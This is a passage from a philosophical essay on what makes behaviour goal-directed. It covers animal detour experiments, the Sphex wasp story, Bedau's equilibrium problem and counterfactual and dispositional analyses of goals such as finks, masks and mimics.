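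Successes can mislead too, because a frustrated animal may wander off, reach the end of the barrier by chance, and see the food from there. Köhler thought the animal's path would show the difference, since a real solution ran in one continuous line and a lucky one zigzagged until the food came into view. He wanted to know whether the animal had worked out the route in its head, which the counterfactual definition doesn't require. If wandering when stuck would get a chicken past almost any fence, the chicken has a fairly reliable way of reaching food despite fences, though one lucky arrival isn't enough to establish that.

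An animal may also keep making a detour that it no longer needs. Thorndike's chickens, after using a roundabout path 75 to 80 times, tended to ignore a shortcut when he opened one. Kabadayi and colleagues describe similar behaviour in dogs. To find out whether an animal goes round because of the barrier, we also have to see what it does when the barrier is gone.

Some of the best experiments on detours use *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), in *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, offered spiders two routes to a lure, one with a gap. The spiders looked over both and took the complete one. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species on a tower above a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. From the tower, a spider could see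 prey at the end of one of two walkways. After climbing down, it could no longer see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the wrong walkway to reach the right one.

All 15 species chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports that 251 spiders chose the right walkway and 15 the wrong one. Each spider had a single trial and no training, so it couldn't have learned the route by trial and error. It also had to start by walking away from where the prey had been, so simple attraction to visible prey can't explain its choice. However, robots without any map have passed a comparable test.

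The spiders in that experiment had no direct route, so it couldn't show whether they would have skipped the detour if they hadn't needed it. Cross and Jackson tested this in a later experiment, reported in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*. It had a single roundabout walkway, and in half the trials a causeway also led straight across the water to the prey. The table shows which way the spiders went after seeing prey from the tower.

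| | Took the roundabout walkway | Went straight towards the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Causeway present | 11 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Causeway absent | 38 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

None of the 49 spiders shown pieces of leaf instead of prey took the walkway. The counts for prey exclude 21 spiders that left the apparatus through an exit at the back.

These results come close to the equation we wrote for Romeo, in which he goes round when there is an obstacle and straight when there is none. The fit is loose because, with no causeway, more than a third of the spiders still went to the water's edge on the side facing the prey. Each spider also had only one trial, so the experiment couldn't show what any particular spider would have done in the other condition. It supports the counterfactual by comparing groups of similar spiders.

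### The wasp and the cricket

The most famous example of an animal failing such a test is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In the popular version, she did this forty times in a row. Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story well known, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

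Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the story to its source and found that later versions had left out conflicting evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that one wasp made forty repetitions, but also that wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after two or three. The Wells, Huxley and Wells textbook of 1931 included a conflicting result from the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham. The engineer D. E. Wooldridge, who appears to have taken the story from that book, omitted the conflicting result in 1963, and later writers quoted Wooldridge.

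| Observer | Wasps | What happened when the observer kept moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Several colonies of *Sphex* | Some kept repeating, one of them forty times; others stopped after a few trials |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One *Sphex* on three different days | Took the prey straight in after four, four and seven repetitions |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repetitions before changing |
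| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* | 12 repeated all fifteen times, 10 broke out, 5 gave up, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

After only a few trials, many of these wasps would seem more rigid than they are. Suppose that each time the cricket moves, a wasp has a 10% chance of dropping the inspection, whatever she did before. The chance that she is still repeating it after n trials is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 66% after four trials, 21% after fifteen and 1.5% after forty. An experimenter who stopped after four would call about two-thirds of these wasps rigid, although every one of them would eventually change. Real wasps don't all have the same chance, as Fabre's colonies show, so even forty trials on one wasp are weak evidence about the next.

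The test is also weaker evidence against goal-directedness than it sounds. Moving the cricket is a displacement, and the wasp recovers from it every time by fetching the cricket back. At the end of her procedure, Brockmann left the prey where the wasp had put it, and the wasp always drew it into the burrow, even after fifteen repetitions. The wasps were persistent, but they did not switch methods when the usual one kept failing.

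The inspection may also be useful. Teschner pointed out that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so they would have to learn a new way of turning if they skipped the visit. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. On a steep slope, one of Teschner's wasps failed six times to grab her caterpillar before it slid away. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, held it above the opening with her legs while she turned, and got it in.

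### One detour and many walls

A single detour shows that a system doesn't only take steps towards its goal, but it leaves several other explanations of the system's behaviour open. On the grid, one system might carry out a fixed list of eight moves whether or not there is a wall. Another might go straight when the way is clear and always go round by row 1 when it is blocked. Both make the same eight-step detour as a system that searches. Suppose each system stops if its next move is impossible, and we try them on different walls in column 3.

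| Wall in column 3 | Only steps nearer | Fixed list of moves | Always round by row 1 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 steps | 8 steps | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| Rows 2 to 4 | stops | 8 steps | 8 steps | 8 steps |
| Rows 1 to 3 | stops | stops | stops | 6 steps |
| Number of possible walls it gets past | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 24 of 32 | 31 of 32 |

Each of the five squares in column 3 can be open or blocked, which gives 32 arrangements, including the one with no wall. Only the searching system gets through in every arrangement that has a way through. Removing the wall exposes the fixed list, much as opening a shortcut exposed the habit in Thorndike's chickens. We have to block the usual detour as well to expose the system that always goes round by row 1.

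In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik taught rats three paths to a food box. The middle-length path joined the shortest one before the box. When a barrier blocked the shortest path before this junction, the rats took the middle path. A barrier beyond the junction blocked both paths, and Tolman and Honzik reported that the rats then took the longest one. A rat that had only learned to try the middle path whenever the shortest was blocked would have taken the middle path and met the same barrier again.

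Kuo asked in the title of a 1937 paper whether the rats' behaviour was "forced movement or insight", and in 1991 Ciancia urged caution because of biases in the method. There is stronger evidence against the result of a different experiment, the 1946 "sunburst" maze, in which Tolman and two colleagues blocked a familiar path and rats picked a new one leading towards the food. Wilson and Wilson, in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, could not reproduce that result with people. elduvelle (2026), a co-author of a meta-analysis of sunburst studies, reports that the most solid attempts to repeat the experiment found completely different results. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, knows of no psychology textbook that mentions the follow-up studies. The failed replications do not directly overturn the 1930 result, because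 the rats in that experiment were choosing among paths they already knew.

Even if a system gets past a wide range of obstacles, some doubt remains about how it does so. A system could store a separate route for each of the 31 passable arrangements of column 3 and do as well as the searching system on all of them. It would be goal-directed over that range under the counterfactual definition, because it would change its route to suit the wall and still arrive. But a wall in column 4 could stop it. There are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, ways to block squares on this small grid, leaving out the start and the goal. A single detour requires only one stored route, but the list gets longer with each new kind of wall that the system gets past.

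## Systems that settle into a state without seeking it

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if you flick it up the side, it comes back. A pendulum with friction swings less and less after each push until it hangs straight down. Both are plastic and persistent, but few people would say they have goals.

The marble also fits all four parts of the definition. We can describe its outcome, being at the bottom, without using the word "goal". It reaches that outcome from anywhere in the bowl. Unlike the cannonball, it behaves differently in different circumstances, rolling left from the right side and right from the left. It also reaches the bottom because its direction depends on where it starts. If we put it on the right and forced it to roll right, it would end up on the table.

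Bedau calls anything that tends towards a steady state an equilibrium system. That state can be rest or a regular cycle, such as the swing of a frictionless pendulum. His "equilibrium problem" is how to exclude the equilibrium systems that have no goals. A definition of goal-directedness can't exclude all equilibrium systems, because some do have goals, such as the system of organs that keeps human blood at about 90% water.

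One response is to count the marble as goal-directed. Nagel refused, because he thought the label would then fit nearly every process and so would be superfluous. He also argued, according to *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, that we can put even classical mechanics into teleological language. Bedau adds that a faulty system would count as pursuing the wrong goal, so a thermostat jammed at 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its goal. This seems less of a problem if a system's goal can differ from the one its designer planned, as with Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon that homed in on the wrong people.

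Another response is that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it settles into. Bedau objects that goal-directed systems then couldn't exist without humans, although there are surely undiscovered forms of life whose goals interest nobody. Interest also isn't enough to give something a goal. The marble doesn't acquire a goal when two people bet on how long it will take to settle, even though they care whether it reaches the bottom.

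### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by adding a condition he took from Sommerhoff. The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that at any moment, and within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure, but explains that Nagel wanted it to rule out processes that result from simple physical law.

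The marble fails the condition because its position settles the force on it. In a round bowl of radius R, gravity pulls a marble back along the surface, and at a horizontal distance d from the centre the strength of the pull is:

pull = weight × d / R

If R is 10 cm, the pull is a tenth of the marble's weight at 1 cm and a fifth at 2 cm. The marble cannot be 2 cm out with no pull on it. A kidney, by contrast, could work at any rate within its limits when the blood is 91% water. The kidney's rate varies with the blood's water content only because of how the body's parts connect.

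Nagel didn't make clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau considers several versions, labeled S1 to S6. He distinguishes deflecting forces, which push a system away from its usual state, from restoring forces, which bring it back.

S1 requires at least two independent variables of any kind, which excludes the marble and the simple pendulum. But a pendulum gains a second variable that can't be worked out from gravity alone if its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the air temperature, or if the whole pendulum hangs from a balloon, so that gravity varies slightly as the balloon rises and falls. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Air resistance and other independent influences affect most real pendulums too, so S1 excludes little except idealised ones.

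In the rubber and balloon pendulums, only gravity brings the bob back. S2 therefore requires two independent restoring forces. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the same place, but this pendulum doesn't have a goal either.

S3 adds that the restoring forces must be coordinated. Gravity and magnetism aren't coordinated, so the magnetic pendulum doesn't satisfy S3. But S3 also wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the blood and not to the other. Bedau also thinks that some more complicated equilibrium systems without goals would satisfy S3.

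S4 requires the restoring forces to be independent of the deflecting ones. All the pendulums fail S4, because the force pulling the bob back depends on how far something has pushed it. But persistence consists in restoring forces that match the deflecting ones, so S4 also excludes the blood and most other goal-directed systems.

S5 was Nagel's reply to this problem, which the philosopher Andrew Woodfield had raised. It requires the two sets of forces to be independent apart from the balance that the system brings about. Nagel's example was the governor on a steam engine, a pair of weighted arms that spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. When someone unhitches the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, because only the linkage connected the spread to the speed. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble. If you shatter the bowl, or just put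 the marble on the table beside it, nothing balances a push on the marble any more.

The table shows which systems count as goal-directed under each condition.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Rubber and balloon pendulums | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Magnetic pendulum | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Kidneys and muscles | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

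The table describes a real marble, which air resistance and wear also affect, so it passes S1, although an idealised marble would fail. None of the five conditions gives "no" in the first three rows and "yes" in the last, as a correct condition would.

The last two rows are identical, so none of these conditions separates the magnetic pendulum from the kidneys and muscles. Some arithmetic shows how alike they are. Suppose a steady breeze pushes the bob with a force of 3 units, and for each centimetre the bob moves, gravity pulls it back with 2 units and the magnet with 1. Suppose also that someone's blood gains 3 units of water a minute, and for each tenth of a percentage point above 90%, the kidneys remove 2 units more and the muscles release 1 unit less. In both cases:

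distance from the usual state = 3 / (2 + 1) = 1

The bob settles 1 cm to one side and the blood settles at 90.1%. This equation describes both, so any argument that only the blood has a goal must rely on something the equation leaves out.

The philosopher Robert Van Gulick suggests S6, which requires that the causal connection between the deflecting and restoring forces not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by imagining a more elaborate pendulum. He hangs it from the bob of another pendulum, powers its magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the length of its rubber band depend on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The system is still a pendulum, even though these changes make the connection extremely indirect.

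Another way to exclude the marble is to require that an internal program guide the behaviour, as Mayr did. He called behaviour like the marble's "teleomatic" because natural laws alone govern it (Lee and McShea, 2020, *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*). According to Okasha, Nagel objected that consistently excluding automatic processes would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Nagel also thought that some programmed processes, such as the knee reflex, have no goal.

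### Whether a goal has to do some good

Bedau concludes that the marble lacks value, and that making its causes more complicated will never add any. In his view, an equilibrium system isn't goal-directed if reaching equilibrium has no value for anything. By contrast, a woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people using the engine.

Bedau uses "good for" to mean promoting the interests of something that can be better or worse off, regardless of what anyone else thinks. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant presumably has no attitude toward water. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a constant supply of water to keep going, but the water isn't good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests.

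He supports this with two cases in which the marble has a use. In one, a creature's sense of balance depends on a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. In the other, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to measure how stable the surface is. The marble moves exactly as before, but now it has a function and contributes to a goal.

But Bedau says only that the organ and the instrument are at least parts of goal-directed systems, and a part need not have the goal of the whole. The creature shifts its body when the marble moves, and it would have shifted differently if the marble had moved differently. A marble in a kitchen bowl has no such effects, so the two cases differ causally as well as in value. Bedau replies that putting a marble in a larger system isn't enough, because a complex solar system could contain a simple equilibrium system without having any goals. That doesn't show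 that value, rather than the way the creature responds, makes the difference in his example.

Goals that benefit nobody are a harder test of Bedau's view. Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon steers towards innocent people and would turn if they ran, but hitting them does no one any good. Bedau adds in a note that a system need not actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. That covers a weapon whose maker wrongly thought it would be useful against its planned target, but not the goal this weapon actually pursues, since nobody intended it to hit these people. A compulsive gambler who crosses the city to a casino, taking a bus when the trains stop, also seems as goal-directed as Romeo, even if he believes the trip is bad for him and everyone else.

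If Bedau said that satisfying the gambler's desire is itself a kind of good, then value would follow from having the goal, and we could no longer use value to find out which systems have goals.

Value is also hard to reconcile with the counterfactual definition. Two identical missiles that would respond identically to every change have the same goal under that definition, even if one hit would save a city and the other would help nobody. Anyone who accepts Bedau's condition must therefore say that what a system would do only partly determines its goals. Bedau accepts this and considers it a reason to abandon purely causal accounts.

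### Goals in small amounts

Other writers count the marble as goal-directed, but only to a very small degree. In one definition from AI safety research, an optimizing system is one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations to a smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley meets this definition, though only weakly. It still reaches the bottom if someone moves it along the slope, but not if someone puts a barrier in its way or reshapes the ball into a cube. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system a stronger optimizer, because the robot could lift the ball over the barrier.

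This definition doesn't imply that the ball has a goal, since it treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class within optimizing systems. A tree that sprouts again after someone cuts it down belongs only to the wider class. Systems also differ in how easily their targets can change. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball somewhere else, but a tiny change to the ball in the valley generally wouldn't change where it settles. The comparison is less clear for a marble in a very shallow dish. If the dish has a radius of curvature of 10 metres, tilting it by one degree moves the marble's resting place by about 17 cm.

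The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock go further and call the ball itself goal-directed. *Upper-directed systems* (McShea 2012) set out an early form of their account, field theory, which explains goal-directedness by a larger structure, or field, that surrounds and guides a smaller thing. For example, the sound from a ship guides a homing torpedo from anywhere within range, which accounts for its plasticity, and keeps guiding it after a current drags it aside, which accounts for its persistence.

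Gravity plays the same role for a ball in a bowl. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, therefore count the ball as goal-directed "to some degree", which depends partly on how many levels of guidance are nested inside one another. The ball has a single level. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its dung away in a straight line, and the systems inside the beetle that respond to the Milky Way have many levels. The beetle also has separate systems for growth, repair and the control of its internal chemistry.

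This partly answers Nagel's worry that the label would fit nearly everything. A thrown ball doesn't return to its path after a gust of wind, and a satellite nudged into a new orbit stays there. Among the things that do qualify, we can still call the beetle far more goal-directed than the marble.

McShea and Babcock also count hurricanes as goal-directed, since they form over warm oceans and restore themselves after disturbances. Rosenblueth and colleagues' requirement that an object supply its own energy would exclude the marble, which rolls only because something lifted it. The requirement may not exclude a hurricane, which runs on energy from the warm air it takes in, somewhat as an animal runs on food.

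Field theory's count of levels is harder to defend. Suppose a marble sits in a small round-bottomed bowl, which sits in a larger bowl. The small bowl settles at the bottom of the large one, and the marble at the bottom of the small one. This arrangement has two levels, but it doesn't seem any more goal-directed than one marble in one bowl. Defenders of field theory could accept that it is very slightly more goal-directed, or say that the levels have to work together. If they choose the second reply, they face the same difficulty as S3, explaining what working together means without excluding the kidneys and muscles.

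McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, argues that goal-directed behaviour arises when a thing is partly free to wander and partly directed by a field. A marble stuck to the bottom of a bowl doesn't qualify because it can't wander, and neither does one on a flat table, because it wouldn't return. Babcock and McShea (2022) likewise hold that nothing is truly teleological unless a different outcome is possible. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, distinguish goal-directedness from self-directedness, and grade agency by the number and depth of the fields inside the agent. A solid marble has no relevant fields inside it, so on this view it can have a very simple goal without being an agent.

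### Whether requiring a detour would help

The marble rolls back when something displaces it, but a ridge in its path stops it. A definition that also required the system to find a way round obstacles would therefore exclude the marble, as it would James's iron filings, which press against a card instead of going round it.

But water can get around obstacles too. A stream flows around a boulder, and if it runs into a hollow, it fills it and spills over the lowest part of the rim. Water gets out of this kind of trap without a planner, whereas the robot that steered by attraction and repulsion got stuck.

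A gas does even better. Suppose the five-by-five grid has a wall across the middle three squares of column 3, leaving 22 open squares, and 2,200 gas molecules begin on the starting square. Each molecule repeatedly moves one square in a random direction, or stays where it is if a wall or an edge blocks it. Eventually there will be about 100 molecules on each open square, including those behind the wall. The gas would reach the far side in 31 of the 32 possible arrangements of column 3, as many as the system that searches.

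Excluding the gas because its molecules only wander would also exclude a chicken that gets past fences by wandering. The chicken stops when it reaches the food, whereas a molecule that has passed the wall can drift back, but a test of detours doesn't measure what happens on arrival.

Requiring detours would also exclude systems that most people want to include. Mayr counted the regulation of body temperature as goal-directed, and Bedau treats it as a classic example. Lee and McShea describe a thermostat as moving a house through a space of possible temperatures, but that space has only one dimension. A house at 17 degrees can't take a detour to 20, because it has to pass through 18 and 19.

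One could instead ask whether the system has another way to get to the same result when its usual method fails. A person who can't sweat can still cool down by moving into the shade. A thermostat with a single heater would fail this test, since the house gets cold if the heater breaks.

The magnetic pendulum, however, would pass. If we take the magnet away while the breeze is blowing, the bob moves out from 1 cm to 1.5 cm, where gravity alone supplies the 3 units needed to hold it. If the muscles stop responding while the blood is gaining water, the excess water in the blood rises from 0.1 to 0.15 percentage points, and the kidneys make up the difference. Kenton and colleagues instead try to separate such cases with a causal test of whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects.

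## Goals that are never reached, and what would have happened

Most people would say that a cat crouching in front of a mousehole all evening is hunting, even if nothing comes out. Yet the cat catches nothing and gets past no obstacles, so a marble in a bowl reaches its outcome far more often than the cat does. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this example in 1963 to object to Braithwaite's account, which lets us ascribe a goal to a system because similar behaviour has succeeded before. An account of goals has to explain how a system that never reaches its goal differs from one that has no goal, a difficulty Tugby calls the problem of failure.

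Braithwaite could answer that other cats have caught mice at other holes, but some kinds of system never succeed. A torpedo that corrects its heading too strongly swings wider at every turn, so every torpedo of that design will miss. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) adds the case of scientists who search for a chemical element that doesn't exist. Missing targets are a particular problem for definitions based on negative feedback if a feedback system has to adjust itself in response to signals from its target, since a mouse that never arrives sends no signals.

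Scheffler considered whether Braithwaite could stop requiring success. The cat would then count as having a goal, but its crouch would fit other outcomes, such as catching a bird, equally well. Tugby thinks this is worse than a gap in our knowledge. If a system's goal depends only on its behaviour, and the behaviour fits both a mouse and a bird, then nothing makes it true that the cat is after the mouse.

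### The simple conditional

The obvious fix, which Woodfield discussed in 1976, is to define goal-directedness by what the cat would do rather than what it has done. In Tugby's version, the cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse by persistent means had one come out of the hole. The means are persistent if the cat would have adapted to whatever the mouse did, for instance by chasing it if it ran.

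The words "if and only if" combine two claims. One is that if a cat is hunting mice, it would have caught the mouse, and the other is that if a cat would have caught the mouse, it is hunting mice. A counterexample to either claim refutes the definition.

Tugby noticed that philosophers have had almost the same argument about dispositions, such as fragility and solubility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, just as a cat can hunt without catching anything. On the simple analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it. The counterexamples to it fall into three groups, and each group has a counterpart for goals.

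| | Does the cat have the goal? | Would it catch the mouse? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink | Yes, until the test begins | No | The owner puts down salmon when the mouse appears |
| Antidote, or mask | Yes, throughout | No | A sealed glass box covers the mouth of the hole |
| Mimic | No | Yes | The cat is lying there because the floor is warm |

### Goals that vanish when tested

Suppose the cat has been hunting mice all evening, but its owner would put down some salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and eat the salmon, so it would not catch the mouse even though it had been hunting mice. The philosopher C. B. Martin published the corresponding objection about dispositions in 1994. He imagined an "electro-fink", a machine that cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. No current would flow if a conductor touched the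 wire, even though the wire is live beforehand.

Tugby found similar cases in older criticism of Nagel. In 1981 Nissen described a man who has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating, and another who has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried. Nissen's examples appeared thirteen years before Martin's, although Lewis remarks in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that Martin's refutation had long been folklore among philosophers.

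Scheffler also described a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. *Teleology* adds that it is freezing outside, so if the door opened, the dog would feel the cold and stay in. If we judged the dog's goal only by what it would do if the door opened, we would have to conclude that it had been pawing at the door in order to stay in the cave.

One objection to such examples concerns timing. If the fink is slow, the response should happen before the fink removes the disposition, and if it is instantaneous, the example is too magical to trust. A fink could instead detect the test coming and act early. For example, the owner might hear the mouse scrabbling and put the salmon down before the mouse emerges. But this relies on backtracking, which means changing the past to include the scrabbling, and the standard reading of a counterfactual keeps the past as it was.

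Lewis answers that many responses take time, so a fink can interrupt them partway. A sensitive, fast-acting circuit-breaker lets some current flow but cuts it off before it can electrocute anyone. Pursuing a goal nearly always takes time too. The cat might have to chase the mouse for half a minute, and the salmon could arrive at any point in the chase.

Someone might also say that the man at the door never had the plain goal of unlocking it, only a readiness to unlock it unless it looked difficult. That is plausible for him because the timidity is his own, but much less plausible for the cat, because the salmon is the owner's plan. Lewis makes this point with a fragile glass that a sorcerer has resolved to protect with a spell if anything strikes it. The glass is exactly like the others from its production line, so it must be as fragile as they are. Suppose two cats that are exactly alike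 crouch at empty holes, and only one has an owner with salmon. If goal-directedness depends on how a system is currently organised, both cats are hunting, but the conditional is true of only one.

### Holding the inner basis steady

A fink removes a disposition's causal basis, which is Lewis's term for whatever inside the thing is responsible for the disposition. Lewis therefore considers what would happen if the stimulus came and the basis stayed. Roughly, on his account, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus came and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response.

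The property B has to be intrinsic because of cases like Willie, a weakling who is dangerous to annoy only because he has a very big brother. Lewis says the relevant disposition belongs to the brother. B must also include everything the thing itself contributes to the cause. Otherwise, a glass with only half of what makes glass fragile would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half.

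Tugby adapts this to the cat by supposing that a mouse appears and the cat keeps certain psychological and physical properties for a while. A causal model shows what this changes. Let M be 1 if a mouse appears, S be 1 if the owner puts down salmon, D be 1 if the cat keeps the inner state behind its hunting, and C be 1 if it catches the mouse. Then:

- S = M (the owner puts down salmon when a mouse appears)
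- D = 1 − S (salmon ends the hunting state)
- C = M × D (the cat catches the mouse if there is one and it is still hunting)

| Supposition | M | S | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual evening | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A mouse appears | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A mouse appears and the hunting state stays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The simple conditional uses the second row, and Lewis's repair uses the third, where M and D are both set from outside. A cat that ignores salmon to chase a mouse is more far-fetched than one that switches to the salmon, but we can still work out what it would do.

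It matters which properties we hold fixed. Lewis rejects holding a thing's whole inner state fixed, because a glass that could not bend or vibrate when struck would not break. Similarly, a cat whose inner state could not change would never see the mouse. But if we hold "the cat's goal" fixed, we have used the word we are trying to define. Lewis avoids both problems by requiring only that some suitable property B exists, without saying what it is. That is fine in a definition, but an experimenter who wanted to hold B fixed in a real cat would have to find out which brain state B is.

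Lewis's version also allows one thing to have opposite dispositions. The man at the door would be disposed to unlock it, because he wants to get in, and disposed to leave it locked, because he is timid. Lewis finds this surprising but harmless. These dispositions don't have to give the man opposite goals, because he isn't persistent about keeping the door locked. If someone else came with a key, he wouldn't try to stop them.

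### Antidotes and the trouble with excluding obstacles

Suppose instead that the salmon is gone but a sealed glass box covers the mouth of the hole. If a mouse came out, the cat would scratch at the glass and catch nothing. Lewis's repair doesn't help, because the cat is still hunting. If G is 1 when the box is there, the last equation becomes C = M × D × (1 − G), so with the box in place C is 0 even when we hold D at 1.

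Philosophers call the glass an antidote or a mask. The term "antidote" comes from the everyday case of poison. *Teleological Dispositions* (Kroll, 2017) uses this example: a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it, even when someone swallows it and then takes the antidote. In Alexander Bird's example from 1998, a pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium.

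Lewis suspected that this problem came only from describing the disposition imprecisely. If so, we should describe a poison as something that kills if swallowed without its antidote, and that correction shows nothing about dispositions in general. The cat's conditional would need a similar correction, "if a mouse came out and there was no glass in the way". But it would also have to exclude a barking dog, a slippery floor, a cramp in the cat's leg and many other things.

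Woodfield proposed a condition on Braithwaite's behalf that covers all these cases, though he did not hold the view himself. The condition is that the behaviour would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacles and nothing essential had been missing. An "obstacle" here is anything that would frustrate the behaviour, so the salmon and the glass both count.

Tugby objects that nobody could list every obstacle, because there may be indefinitely many. If we define an obstacle as whatever would prevent the outcome, the proposal means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of any outcome. The cat and the mousehole would both land on the Moon if nothing prevented it, but neither has that as a goal.

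Referring to "ideal" conditions doesn't solve this. *Teleology* points out that we would need some idea of the dog's goal to decide which conditions were ideal. The frost outside the cave is bad for a dog that wants a walk in the sun, but perfect for one that wants to roll in the snow.

Persistence avoids this flaw, even though we also define a disturbance by its effect on the outcome, because it requires the system to compensate for some of the things that would otherwise stop it. Woodfield's clause doesn't require the system to deal with any of them. The cat does nothing to compensate for gravity, so it isn't persistent about getting to the Moon. Requiring success in some possible circumstances therefore keeps the definition from being empty. We still have to decide which failures to excuse, including whether to excuse the cat's failure to get through the glass.

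Some philosophers defend the conditional analysis of dispositions. *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) acknowledges that most philosophers reject it, but argues that a reformulated version can deal with masks. According to Kroll, Choi denies that finks and masks are counterexamples even to the simple analysis. Kroll replies that if Choi were right, it would be hard to explain why so many people have found the examples convincing.

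### Behaviour that imitates a goal

Suppose a cat is dozing by a mousehole because a hot-water pipe runs under the floor there. If a mouse came out, the cat would wake up and catch it, but the cat isn't lying there to catch mice. *Teleology* distinguishes latent goal-directedness, like that of a heat-seeking missile in its holding bay, from the active kind the missile has after launch. We could say that the dozing cat has the latent kind. But a cat that was hunting by the mousehole would also catch a mouse if one came out, so this simple conditional can't be used to determine which cat is hunting now.

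The best-known mimic in the debate about dispositions is a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise would bring the Hater of Styrofoam, who would tear it apart. Lewis, who credits the story to Daniel Nolan, suggests that fragile things have to break by a certain direct and standard process, but adds that some dispositions have no such requirement. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences so that other infections can kill the patient.

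Like the virus, a system with a goal may rely on something else to reach it. A man who wants a door open may phone a locksmith, so we can't exclude mimics by requiring a system to reach its outcome directly. Persistence is a better test. If the locksmith didn't come, the man would phone another one. A dozing cat would also get a mouse if her owner caught it and fed it to her, but if the owner were out, she might go on dozing.

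Douglas Ehring's 1984 example of a bird of prey is a harder case. The bird consistently misses its mark, so it generally wounds its prey without killing it. Ehring stipulates that its goal is to kill. Yet "if prey appeared, the bird would kill it" is false, and "if prey appeared, the bird would wound it" is true, so the simple conditional gives the wrong goal. Tugby notes that we could also treat this as an antidote case, for example by supposing that the prey casts unusual shadows that disorient the bird.

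The bird is less of a problem if we look at more than one conditional. If the prey were so frail that the usual blow would kill it, a bird that was persistent about wounding would hit more gently, while one trying to kill would hit as hard as usual. We could also leave wounded prey within reach and see whether the bird strikes again. Ehring could stipulate that the bird would pass all these tests for wounding, hitting frail prey gently and leaving wounded prey alone. But then it would be hard to see why we should think it was trying to kill, unless the goal depended on something in the bird's mind that never affected what it did.

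Considering more conditionals also gives us more candidates for the system's goal. The hunting cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so we need some way to tell which outcome it is pursuing.

### A suitable proportion of cases

*On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) proposes that a thing is disposed to respond in certain conditions if and only if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which those conditions hold. The proposal therefore does not rely on a single conditional.

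Suppose a mouse might come out in 1,000 different ways. The cat catches it in 700 of them. In the rest, the mouse is too fast (250), glass is in the way (30), or the owner puts down salmon (20). A cat that is afraid of mice might catch the mouse in only 5, when it runs into the cat's paws. If catching the mouse in half the cases is enough to count as hunting, the first cat is hunting and the frightened one isn't. The first cat still counts as hunting on an evening when the owner has salmon ready, and we don't have to list every possible obstacle or make exceptions for them.

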